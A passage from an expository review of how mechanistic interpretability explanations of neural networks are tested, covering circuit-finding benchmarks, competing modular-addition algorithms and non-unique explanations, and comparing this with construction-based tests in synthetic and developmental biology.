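The rankings differ a lot. Exact patching did worse than chance on the planted circuit but had the best score on GPT-2 small. Information flow matched the input version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but did far worse on both language models. Only the activation version of EAP-IG did well in all three columns.

This is weaker evidence against planted circuits than it first appears. The first column measures whether a method found the right edges, and the other two measure whether its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. A method could do well on one and badly on the other even in the same network. Mueller and colleagues also calculated CMD with counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that use it in their search. EAP with mean ablation lacked that advantage and did much worse on GPT-2 small, yet it ranked the planted edges slightly better.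 The comparison also includes only one planted network, and exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow. Measuring CMD on the planted network as well would show how far the two kinds of score agree on the same network.

Comparing methods by precision and recall also requires a single correct list of edges, which a trained model may not have. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. They grouped the copied tokens by how common they were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

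If two 10-edge circuits work equally well and share 6 edges, a method that returns one of them has only 60% precision and recall when scored against the other. A planted network avoids this ambiguity because its builder chose the circuit, so good scores on it don't show how a method will behave when several circuits work equally well.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested their procedure on small transformers trained either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The researchers chose these two rules but not which components would carry them out. In six of these networks, ablation showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit-finding procedure detected the difference. This is some evidence that such methods work on mechanisms that develop during training. The test is less independent than one on a planted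 circuit, because the researchers used ablation both to establish the right answer and to look for it.

Gupta and colleagues propose training each network to implement many circuits, which would make it more like a language model. Researchers could also plant a circuit with a backup path and check whether a method finds both paths. ACDC would probably miss one, because removing the first path it reached would not change the network's output while the second still worked.

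## Different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour

An explanation can pass an ablation or construction test and still be wrong, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria.

Researchers have compared different mechanisms for one task most closely in modular addition, where they can write each candidate algorithm as a formula.

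### Adding with waves

In addition modulo p, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, the sum 3 + 5 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. A network can solve this task by giving each possible answer c the logit

sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where each k is a frequency. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers the waves are out of step and mostly cancel. With p = 7, the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are enough, since k and 7 − k give the same cosine. For a = 3 and b = 5, the logits are:

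| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The frequency k = 1 alone would rank the right answer first, but only 0.38 ahead of its neighbours. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.5.

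Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out a complete set of weights that computes this sum. His network has one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the total, which produces the product of the two waves. Writing x and y for the angles of the two waves,

2 cos(x) cos(y) = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y),

and the first term on the right depends on a + b, as required. Each wave also has a phase, which is its starting point. If the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the neuron's output wave, the useful terms line up across neurons. The other terms keep random phases and cancel when the network is wide enough.

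Gromov then trained networks of the same design and found that their weights were also waves and roughly obeyed the rule about phases. This is better evidence than most construction tests provide, because he compared the weights as well as the answers. The match was not exact, because training adjusted the phases so that the unwanted terms cancelled better than they would with random phases. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar resemblance between hand-set and trained weights for sums of four numbers.

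Other networks could produce the same logits by different steps, because the formula doesn't specify how the network combines a and b.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) describes two algorithms for addition modulo p. Both place each number a on a circle at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and k is an integer.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, as one does when working out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. This requires multiplication:

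cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Attention can do the multiplying, because it multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the input.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, and pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on the same line through the centre, though sometimes on opposite sides of the centre. The network therefore has to treat opposite sides alike and double the angle from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). It can do both with absolute values, since |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is approximately cos(2t). Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

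The resulting logits for one circle are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer comes first unless it is zero. It does reduce the lead when a and b are far apart on the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the following pairs all have the sum 1:

| Pair | Logit of the right answer, clock | Logit of the right answer, pizza |
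|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The algorithm fails if a and b are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

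### Measurements that separate the two

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both learned to add perfectly, so the researchers could not tell them apart by their answers and compared them on two other measures.

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the responses match and the score is 100%. In the clock algorithm, the responses generally differ.

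*Distance irrelevance* is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation among all pairs. A score near 0 means that a − b largely determines the logit, as the pizza formula predicts.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | 99.4% | 0.17 |
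| Ordinary attention | 33.4% | 0.85 |

For further evidence, Zhong and colleagues ablated everything in the number vectors except one circle. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. The other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

When the fixed-attention network had only one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula explained about 75%, even though it omits the factor that distinguishes the two algorithms. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have taken the 75% as support for it.

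Networks moved from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern as the researchers strengthened the attention, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they changed. Many networks fit neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers had number vectors that formed circles by the researchers' standard, as did 6–12% of transformers with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these other networks for future work.

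### Doubts about the clock

Later researchers questioned whether any network learns the clock algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied MLPs and transformers of one to four layers. They argue that all of them approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer fits all the frequencies. The number of frequencies the networks used grew with the logarithm of p, as the theory predicts.

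On this account, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but use different data structures to keep track of their place.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They grouped the first layer of MLP neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. These inputs should form a circle if attention has already added the angles, as in the clock algorithm, but fill a disc if it has only averaged the points. The researchers tested the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found a disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. In both networks the neurons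 were also most active when a and b were close together.

The disc is good evidence that attention does not finish adding the angles before the MLP layer, but the two networks still differ greatly in gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the definition of "algorithm" is.

The clock account had passed several tests before anyone raised these doubts. According to McCracken and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues had supported it with ablations, and it later passed the more lenient version of the check by Palumbo and colleagues.

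In the same study, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained an MLP that received the two number vectors side by side instead of added together. The inputs to its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. They show that the inputs form a torus when the phases of the two input waves are independent, and a disc when the phases are equal. Gromov drew his hand-set phases independently, so his built network should have the torus. A construction test could therefore mislead here, because his network could give the same answers as a trained transformer while arranging its activations differently.

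### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Comparing networks does not show how many explanations fit a single network. Méloux and colleagues studied this question using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first searched for circuits by deleting everything in the network outside each candidate and checking whether the remaining part still gave the right answers. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in each successful circuit. The choice is often ambiguous. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when neither input is true, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. It is an OR gate if everything above 0.25 counts as true, but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.75. An assignment also had to be consistent from one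 layer to the next.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from algorithms. They found 56 logical formulas equivalent to XOR, chose two, and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network where each might be implemented. All the explanations they counted had perfect scores:

| Criterion | Requirement | Number that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit error | The circuit alone always gives the right answer | 85 circuits |
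| Consistency | The gates assigned to neurons agree with the computation at every step | 45,543 interpretations, about 536 per circuit |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | Every swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts | 159 mappings, covering both algorithms |

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

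These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and the 159 mappings contain only two algorithms. XOR also has just four inputs, apart from added random noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. But the problem persisted with more varied data. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

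### Different circuits that do the same job

If a search returns different circuits in a language model, the model might contain several mechanisms, or the search might be selecting different parts of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with the 75 circuits they extracted from five Pythia models. In the copying task, the model is given a random sequence of words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and must complete the repetition. The researchers used four groups of words, from rarer to more common, and a mixture of all four.

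The circuits differed even when the task stayed the same. In the largest model, three circuits extracted using words from the same group shared only 21–27% of their edges. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the data used to extract the others as on its own.

Differences between the word groups had little effect too. Edges that appeared with only one group achieved 0% accuracy by themselves. When the researchers added them to the edges shared by all the groups, accuracy on the other groups rose 81–97% as much as it did on the edges' own group. That group's advantage was not statistically significant in any model when the researchers used mean ablation instead of resampling. The core that recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model consisted of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. Edges found in all five recovered much less, with 14% of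 the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model.

Node-level scoring could hide this difference because it also keeps connections that the search rejected. Keeping those connections raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A researcher using node-level scores might have thought the small core was nearly complete.

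Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps between groups worked almost as well as swaps within a group. But in later layers the stream already contains the answer, so a swap there could succeed even if the model had computed the answer differently for the two groups. The transfer of edges between groups is more convincing evidence of a shared mechanism.

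They conclude that the search samples from a set of equivalent circuits, and recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. Their tests could miss an advantage below about 1–3 percentage points, and they did not look for differences between token positions or within components. The result also concerns only the circuits. It supports a single claim about location, with interchangeable parts, but doesn't determine which algorithm those parts carry out.

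### Comparing networks without explaining them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks share an explanation without having to state that explanation. The test uses variants of each network that should work the same way as the original. If networks A and B share an explanation, B should resemble A about as closely as A's own variants do.

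The test has four steps:

1. Make a variant of A by changing components that its circuit doesn't use.
2. Record the activations of A, the variant and B on the same task.
3. Score 1 if A is at least as similar to its variant as to B, and 0 if it is not.
4. Do the same starting from B, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

To measure similarity, they check how well a linear transformation of one network's activations predicts the other's, in both directions. If s is the total score, then

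congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Suppose n is 100. If A and B work differently, each network will nearly always be closer to its own variant, so s will be about 200 and congruity about 0. If they work the same way, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s will be about 100. For example, if s is 52 + 46 = 98, congruity is 0.98.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and compiled each into a transformer. They then trained 100 variants of each solution with the method Gupta and colleagues had used for InterpBench. All the variants were at least 96% accurate.

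Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different solutions that sort, and 0.01 between solutions that sort and solutions that count. A test of accuracy would have found almost no difference among the 600 networks, whereas congruity distinguished the six algorithms and showed that four of them were similar.

Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the name task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one in Pythia models of every size. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in the same family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. Two of the Pythia models also resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and Sun and Toneva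 aren't sure why.

The test depends on several assumptions:

- The variants must really preserve the original mechanism. For the language models, this means that the circuit found earlier must be correct, so the test inherits the weaknesses of ablation.
- The two networks must give similar outputs on the task.
- Small changes in a circuit must cause only proportionate changes in the activations.
- A linear transformation must be able to capture the relevant similarities.

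The last assumption could make two networks with the same algorithm look different. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network, it began to store each target position as a single quantity instead of a category. A linear transformation can turn the categories into the quantity, but it can't recover all the categories from the quantity. Allowing any transformation would not solve this, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem on unrestricted alignment maps implies that almost any two networks that solve the task would then match.

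Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. The four sorting solutions averaged 0.43, although Sun and Toneva count them as different. GPT-2 scored 0.48 when they compared how it does two different tasks, naming parts of speech and predicting ordinary text.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply to these results is that a useful explanation doesn't need to be unique, a position Méloux and colleagues discuss without fully adopting. If a researcher wants to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, or how it will respond when someone changes an activation, two explanations that both predict this correctly are equally useful. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds, arguing that its explanations let researchers predict and control a model. Similarly, in physics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical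 predictions.

The reply works well for the circuits in the Pythia models. The circuits have different edges, but choosing one over another would seldom cause a researcher to mispredict which prompts the model can complete.

This argument is less persuasive when the explanations agree only on tested cases. The two versions of mechanics are known to agree in general, but explanations of a network have usually passed tests on only a sample of inputs and a few kinds of intervention, and they may disagree elsewhere. For example, the clock and pizza formulas choose the same answer for nearly every sum. But if an engineer shrank the fixed-attention network to one circle, it would fail on numbers that are far apart, and an engineer relying on the clock formula would not expect that.

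Competing explanations sometimes imply different results for a feasible experiment. In the XOR example, suppose the neuron that outputs 0, 0.5 or 1 is outputting 1, and a researcher changes that output to 0.5. If the neuron acts as an OR gate, the change should make no difference, because both values count as "true". If it acts as an AND gate, the change should turn "true" into "false" and may alter the answer. This experiment would be more informative than finding more circuits that score perfectly on ordinary inputs.

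Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who do want a unique explanation. These could require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to show that whatever it leaves out has no causal role. They acknowledge that even this might not be enough, and that some behaviours may never have a single best explanation.

### What a built network should match

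A hand-built network provides stronger evidence if it resembles the trained network in its internal activations, responses to intervention and errors, as well as its answers.

Two networks can store the same quantity in different directions, so a researcher comparing their activations can fit a linear map between them on some inputs and test it on others. For modular addition, the comparison should reveal whether the activations at a given layer form a circle, a disc or a torus, because an invertible linear map cannot turn one of these shapes into another. The comparison should cover every step that the explanation describes, since networks that differ in their middle layers may match again by the last layer.

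To compare how the trained and built networks respond to intervention, the researcher makes the same change in both. If the trained network gets certain sums wrong when only one circle remains, the built one should get the same sums wrong. Small changes can also reveal a difference in mechanism. A hand-built clock network would not have matched the gradient symmetricity of the fixed-attention network, even though both add perfectly. Self-repair complicates this comparison in language models, because an ablation will usually impair a built network without backup components more than it impairs the original.

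Errors can be useful evidence because there are usually many ways to get an answer wrong. Suppose two networks are each right on 90% of inputs. They will both be wrong on about 1% of inputs if they fail for unrelated reasons, but this could rise to 10% if they share a weakness. A network that makes no mistakes, like the ones that add modulo 59, has to be tested on its confidence or on the mistakes it makes after an intervention.

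Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. The circuits were right on about 88–96% of prompts from their own word groups. Two circuits with accuracies in that range would agree on roughly 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so the reported agreement does not show that the circuits fail on the same prompts.

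## Building as a test in developmental and synthetic biology

Developmental biologists, who study how a fertilised egg grows into a body, usually test an explanation by disabling a gene (a knockout) and observing what goes wrong in the embryo. Since about 2000, synthetic biologists have also tested explanations by construction. They choose genes that should carry out a proposed mechanism, insert them into cells that don't normally use it, and check whether the expected behaviour appears.

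### What a knockout leaves untested

Davies and Glykofrydis (2020), in *Engineering pattern formation and morphogenesis*, argue that knockouts can test whether a part is necessary, but that researchers have to build a system to learn whether the proposed principles are sufficient. In their example, someone explains helicopter flight by the engine, the transmission and the main rotor. Removing any of these causes a crash, so every experiment seems to confirm the explanation. But the explanation leaves out the tail rotor, which stops the body from spinning. Anyone who built a helicopter from those three parts would notice the problem at once.

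*A library of mammalian effector modules for synthetic morphology* (Cachat, Liu and colleagues, 2014) makes the same criticism of experiments on embryos, in which researchers usually inactivate a key component and confirm that some event no longer happens.

The knockouts in the helicopter example fail partly because they remove only parts that the explanation already mentions. Removing every part in turn would have shown that the tail rotor is necessary. Even then, a researcher who wrongly thought the rotor pushed the helicopter forward could remove it, watch the helicopter crash, and keep that belief. If they built a helicopter based on that belief, they would mount the rotor facing backwards, and the body would still spin.

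### An oscillator made of three genes

Some processes in an embryo repeat on a schedule, such as the formation of the blocks of tissue that later become vertebrae. Biologists had proposed that delayed negative feedback drives many of these cycles. In this kind of feedback, a gene produces a protein that eventually causes the gene to switch off, the protein decays, and the gene becomes active again. Natural oscillators have many more parts, so it was unclear whether this feedback alone could produce a cycle in a living cell.

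In 2000, Elowitz and Leibler tested it in the bacterium *E. coli* with a circuit called the repressilator. The circuit has three genes, each producing a protein that switches off the next gene in a ring. LacI switches off the gene for TetR, TetR switches off the gene for cI, and cI switches off the gene for LacI.

Suppose a cell starts with plenty of cI, which stops it from making LacI. As the remaining LacI decays, the cell starts to make TetR, and TetR stops the production of cI. Once the cI has decayed, LacI returns and shuts down TetR, which allows cI to build up again. Each gene therefore inhibits itself after a delay. Without the delay, the three proteins would settle at steady, low levels.

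Elowitz and Leibler tracked the cycle with a fluorescent protein controlled by TetR. Its brightness rose and fell in only about 40% of the cells, but a chemical that blocks LacI stopped the oscillation, which is good evidence that the circuit caused it. The cycles also varied in length and strength and were not synchronized across cells. Delayed negative feedback is therefore enough to make a cell oscillate, but it doesn't by itself explain the reliable timing of an embryo.

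In 2016 Potvin-Trottier and colleagues found two causes of the irregularity. One was that a gene repressed by TetR becomes active again only when about five TetR molecules remain in the cell, and such small numbers vary a lot by chance. If molecules disappear independently, a count that averages n typically varies by about √n, which is 45% of the average when n is 5 but only 10% when n is 100. They added stretches of DNA that bind TetR without controlling any gene, so that the repressed gene became active while more TetR molecules were left.

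The other problem was the fluorescent protein used to observe the oscillator. Its gene was on a separate piece of DNA, and cells had different numbers of copies. The protein competed with the three repressors for the machinery that breaks down proteins, so the number of copies affected how long the repressors lasted and therefore the length of the cycle. Removing this competition and adding the extra binding sites reduced the standard deviation of the cycle length from 35% of the mean to 14%.

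The redesign also raised a new question about natural genomes, which contain many binding sites with no apparent function. Some of these sites might steady a gene's timing in the same way.

The repressilator's success does not mean that natural oscillators use a ring of three repressors. The review *Time-keeping and decision-making in living cells* describes a later oscillator in *E. coli* based on an activator and an inhibitor, and one in mammalian cells that combines positive feedback with delayed negative feedback.

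### Responding to the middle of a gradient

Cells in an embryo can develop differently depending on the local concentration of a morphogen, a signalling molecule that spreads from a source. Some genes are active only at intermediate concentrations, whereas a gene that switched on above a threshold would also be active close to the source. One proposed explanation is a network in which the morphogen activates the gene by one route and inhibits it by another, and the two routes have different sensitivities.

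Basu and colleagues built such a network in *E. coli* in 2005. Its output was green fluorescent protein, whose production could be switched off by either of two repressors, one strong and one weak. The morphogen made the cell stop producing the strong repressor and start producing the weak one.

| Morphogen | Strong repressor | Weak repressor | Fluorescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Present | Almost absent | Off |
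| Medium | Absent | Present, but too little to work | On |
| High | Absent | Enough to work | Off |

The researchers placed bacteria that produced the morphogen in the middle of a layer of bacteria carrying the network. A green ring appeared around the source, as the explanation predicted.

Greber and Fussenegger obtained the same kind of response in mammalian cells in 2010 with a different arrangement of genes. Both arrangements are therefore sufficient to produce it, and biologists have to study an embryo to learn which one it uses. The experimenters also supplied the gradient themselves, so they tested how cells can respond to a gradient but not how an embryo creates one.

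*Using synthetic biology to understand development* describes another circuit in *E. coli*, built to test whether two genes that inhibit each other could form a sharp boundary between regions of tissue. One morphogen spread from the bottom of a grid of bacterial colonies and another from the left. A sharp diagonal line formed between the areas where each gene was active, even though the morphogen concentrations changed throughout the experiment. The circuit took many rounds of redesign, mainly to adjust how much of each repressor the cells made and how quickly it broke down. The mechanism depends on these quantities, which a diagram of two genes inhibiting each other leaves out.

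### Splitting identical cells into two types

Neighbouring cells that start out the same often develop into different types. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, which involves two cell-surface proteins, Delta and Notch. Delta on one cell activates Notch on its neighbours, and active Notch makes those neighbours produce less Delta. If one cell has slightly more Delta than its neighbours, it suppresses their Delta, they inhibit it less in return, and the difference grows.

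In embryos, cells often split into two types alongside unequal cell division, so biologists did not know whether signalling alone could cause the split. In *Synthetic lateral inhibition governs cell-type bifurcation with robust ratios*, Matsuda, Koga and colleagues (2015) tested this in hamster cells that do not normally make Delta. They added a gene for Delta and a repressor that switches that gene off when Notch is active.

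This was not enough to produce cells with high levels of Delta. The researchers also had to add more copies of the repressor gene and a feedback loop involving a protein called Lunatic fringe (Lfng). Active Notch increases Lfng production, and Lfng strengthens the binding between Notch and Delta. With these additions, genetically identical cells formed two stable types, one with high Delta and one with active Notch, without dividing unequally.

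This is close to the helicopter example, because building the mechanism exposed a part that the simple explanation had left out. But Matsuda and colleagues also found that the Lfng loop could split the cells by itself, so the success of the whole circuit is weak evidence that repressing Delta was essential to the split. It is also unclear whether embryos need Lfng for this purpose, since stronger repression in their cells might be enough.

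*Engineering cell circuits* (2015), an article from RIKEN, the research institute where the team worked, reports that the ratio of the two cell types was stable. When the researchers separated the cells and mixed them again in different proportions, the number of each type returned to about what it had been before. However, the cells did not form the regular arrangements seen in embryos. The circuit can explain how two types arise and why their ratio is steady, but something else must determine how the cells are arranged.

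### A pattern from Nodal and Lefty

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that two substances that react and diffuse can form a pattern in a uniform tissue. In the best-known version, an activator increases production of both itself and an inhibitor, which spreads further. A small chance excess of the activator then grows into a patch, while the inhibitor prevents other patches from forming nearby. Two proteins in vertebrate embryos seemed to fit this description, Nodal as the activator and Lefty as the inhibitor.

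Sekine, Shibata and Ebisuya (2018), in *Synthetic mammalian pattern formation driven by differential diffusivity of Nodal and Lefty*, built the system in human kidney cells. They also made a version of Lefty that spreads no further than Nodal, by attaching the section of Nodal that limits Nodal's range.

| Circuit | Result |
|---|---|
| Nodal increases its own production | All the cells became active within 42 hours |
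| Nodal also increases production of Lefty | Active and inactive patches formed by 36 hours and stayed in place, repeating about every 400 micrometres |
| As above, but with short-range Lefty | Almost uniform, with no pattern |

The comparison between the last two circuits is the most informative, because they differ mainly in one property that is essential according to the theory. The altered Lefty was also a slightly weaker inhibitor, but this is unlikely to explain the missing pattern. The cells were uniformly active in 8 of the 12 cell lines with short-range Lefty and uniformly inactive in the other 4, which suggests that inhibition was still strong in some lines.

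Sekine and colleagues also estimated how much faster Lefty diffuses. If a protein spreads from a source with diffusion coefficient D and breaks down at rate γ, its concentration falls to about 37% of the starting value over a distance

λ = √(D/γ), so D = γλ².

They measured λ as 28.7 micrometres for Nodal and 99.8 for Lefty, and found that Lefty breaks down 2.4 times as fast. Lefty's diffusion coefficient is therefore about 2.4 × (99.8/28.7)² ≈ 29 times Nodal's, which is comparable to estimates from zebrafish embryos.

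Only two of the nine cell lines with the complete circuit formed a pattern, so the genes were not sufficient under all conditions. The mechanism is also uncertain. In one mathematical model, Lefty only competes with Nodal for receptors, and the result is a true Turing pattern, which looks much the same whatever the starting conditions. In another, Lefty also binds directly to Nodal, which produces what Sekine and colleagues call a solitary pattern. Patches grow from local disturbances until the inhibitor stops them, so the final arrangement depends on where they started. When the researchers changed the initial mixture of active and inactive cells, the pattern changed, which favours the solitary mechanism. Although they knew every gene they had added, they needed further experiments to determine how the system worked.

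In *Nodal patterning without Lefty inhibitory feedback is functional but fragile* (Rogers, Lord and colleagues, 2017), researchers disabled both of the zebrafish's *lefty* genes. None of the 55 embryos developed normally, and they lacked hearts and eyes. Removing Lefty breaks the feedback loop in which Nodal triggers its own inhibitor, but it also raises the overall level of Nodal signalling. Either change could have caused the damage, so this result alone doesn't show that an embryo needs the feedback loop.

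To separate the effect of inhibition from that of feedback, Rogers and colleagues treated embryos lacking Lefty with a drug that inhibits Nodal signalling. The drug acted throughout the embryo regardless of the amount of Nodal, so there was no feedback. At suitable doses, the embryos looked normal and grew into fertile adults. Transplanting a small group of Lefty-producing cells far from where embryos normally make Lefty also worked in 40 of 90 cases. The embryo therefore needs some inhibition of Nodal, but it can develop without the feedback loop. The loop does make development more reliable, since the drug-treated embryos tolerated small changes in Nodal signalling less well.

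The drug treatment resembles mean ablation in a neural network because it replaces a varying signal with a roughly constant one. Disabling both genes is closer to zero ablation. A researcher who had only disabled the genes would have concluded that the feedback was essential.

### When a built system misleads

Building was proposed as a test of understanding long before the repressilator. In 1912 the French biologist Stéphane Leduc wrote that anyone who understands a phenomenon in a living organism should be able to reproduce it in isolation. He made inorganic structures that looked remarkably like living things, but the resemblance was mostly coincidental, because the processes that produced the shapes were different from those by which organisms grow. Interest in synthetic biology largely disappeared after the First World War.

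A modern system made of living cells can also produce a lifelike pattern by an unnatural mechanism. Davies and Glykofrydis describe human kidney cells engineered to produce one of two adhesion molecules, each of which sticks mainly to its own kind. When the researchers mixed the two populations at random, the cells began to separate by type. Cells could not easily cross areas occupied by the other type, so the separation stopped partway, leaving patches. Biologists have not found an embryo that makes patterns this way, perhaps because the boundaries between patches are weak and the method does not work well at larger scales.

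Oliver Huidobro, Tica and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic spatial patterning in bacteria*, accept that successfully engineering a mechanism does not imply that it occurs in nature. Other advocates of the approach concede that the only way to discover how a particular event happens in an embryo is to study that embryo. Construction can narrow the candidates to mechanisms that work, but several may remain. For example, *Advances in engineered models of peri-gastrulation* reviews laboratory models of the early embryo in which stem cells form rings of different tissues. Some researchers explain the rings by reaction and diffusion, while others reject that explanation in favour of a moving wave of signals.

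A failed build can be misleading too, because the cells may not have carried out the intended mechanism. *Gene syntax defines supercoiling-mediated transcriptional feedback* (Johnstone, Love and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. The researchers inserted pairs of genes into human stem cells and changed only their order. The same gene, with the same control sequence, was 24 times as active in one position as in the other.

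The cause appears to be DNA twisting. As a cell copies a gene into RNA, the copying machinery overtwists the DNA ahead of it and undertwists the DNA behind. Overtwisted DNA is harder to open, so an active gene can suppress the next gene. If the two genes point away from each other, activity in one increases activity in the other. Sequences meant to insulate genes from their surroundings did not remove the effect. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same circuit diagram, use the same parts and get different results, and a failure might not be evidence against the principle being tested.

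One safeguard is to perform an ablation on the built system. Cachat and colleagues gave human cells a gene they could switch on to make caspase-2, a protein that triggers a natural form of cell death. When they activated the gene, many cells died, but the engineering could have poisoned them in some other way. The researchers therefore added a drug that blocks caspases, and most of the cells survived. This is good evidence that the cells had died by the intended mechanism. Showing that the added gene had no other effects would be much harder, because it would require measuring activity across the whole genome.

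Researchers have also built robots and computational models to test theories of child development. Oudeyer (2017), in *What do we learn about development from baby robots?*, describes a pair of mechanical legs, made by Tad McGeer, that walked down a gentle slope much as a person does, without a motor or computer. This shows that walking doesn't require constant calculation by a brain, although it doesn't establish how much calculation a child's brain does. In another experiment, engineers programmed a robot to favour activities in which its predictions were improving. It often went from random movements to grasping an object and then to exchanging sounds with another robot, though nobody had programmed that order. Simmering, Triesch and colleagues (2010), in *A dialogue on the role of computational modeling in developmental science*, warn that, as in synthetic biology, modellers can adjust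 numbers until a model fits the data, and different models can make the same predictions. One of their characters suggests that the conditions under which a model fails are often the most informative.

### Noise, scarce resources and the cost of success

Building a mechanism that works in a living cell is hard because molecules are few and behave randomly, the new genes compete with the cell's own for energy and machinery, and unplanned interactions are almost unavoidable. A mechanism that works mathematically can be hard to build even outside cells. According to *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, chemists did not report a Turing pattern in a real chemical reaction until 1990, almost 40 years after Turing proposed the idea. Oliver Huidobro and colleagues explain that such patterns are even harder to produce in cells because they appear only within a narrow range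 of conditions, which biologists have few ways to adjust precisely. A mechanism that works in cells has therefore passed a demanding test, even if no embryo uses it.

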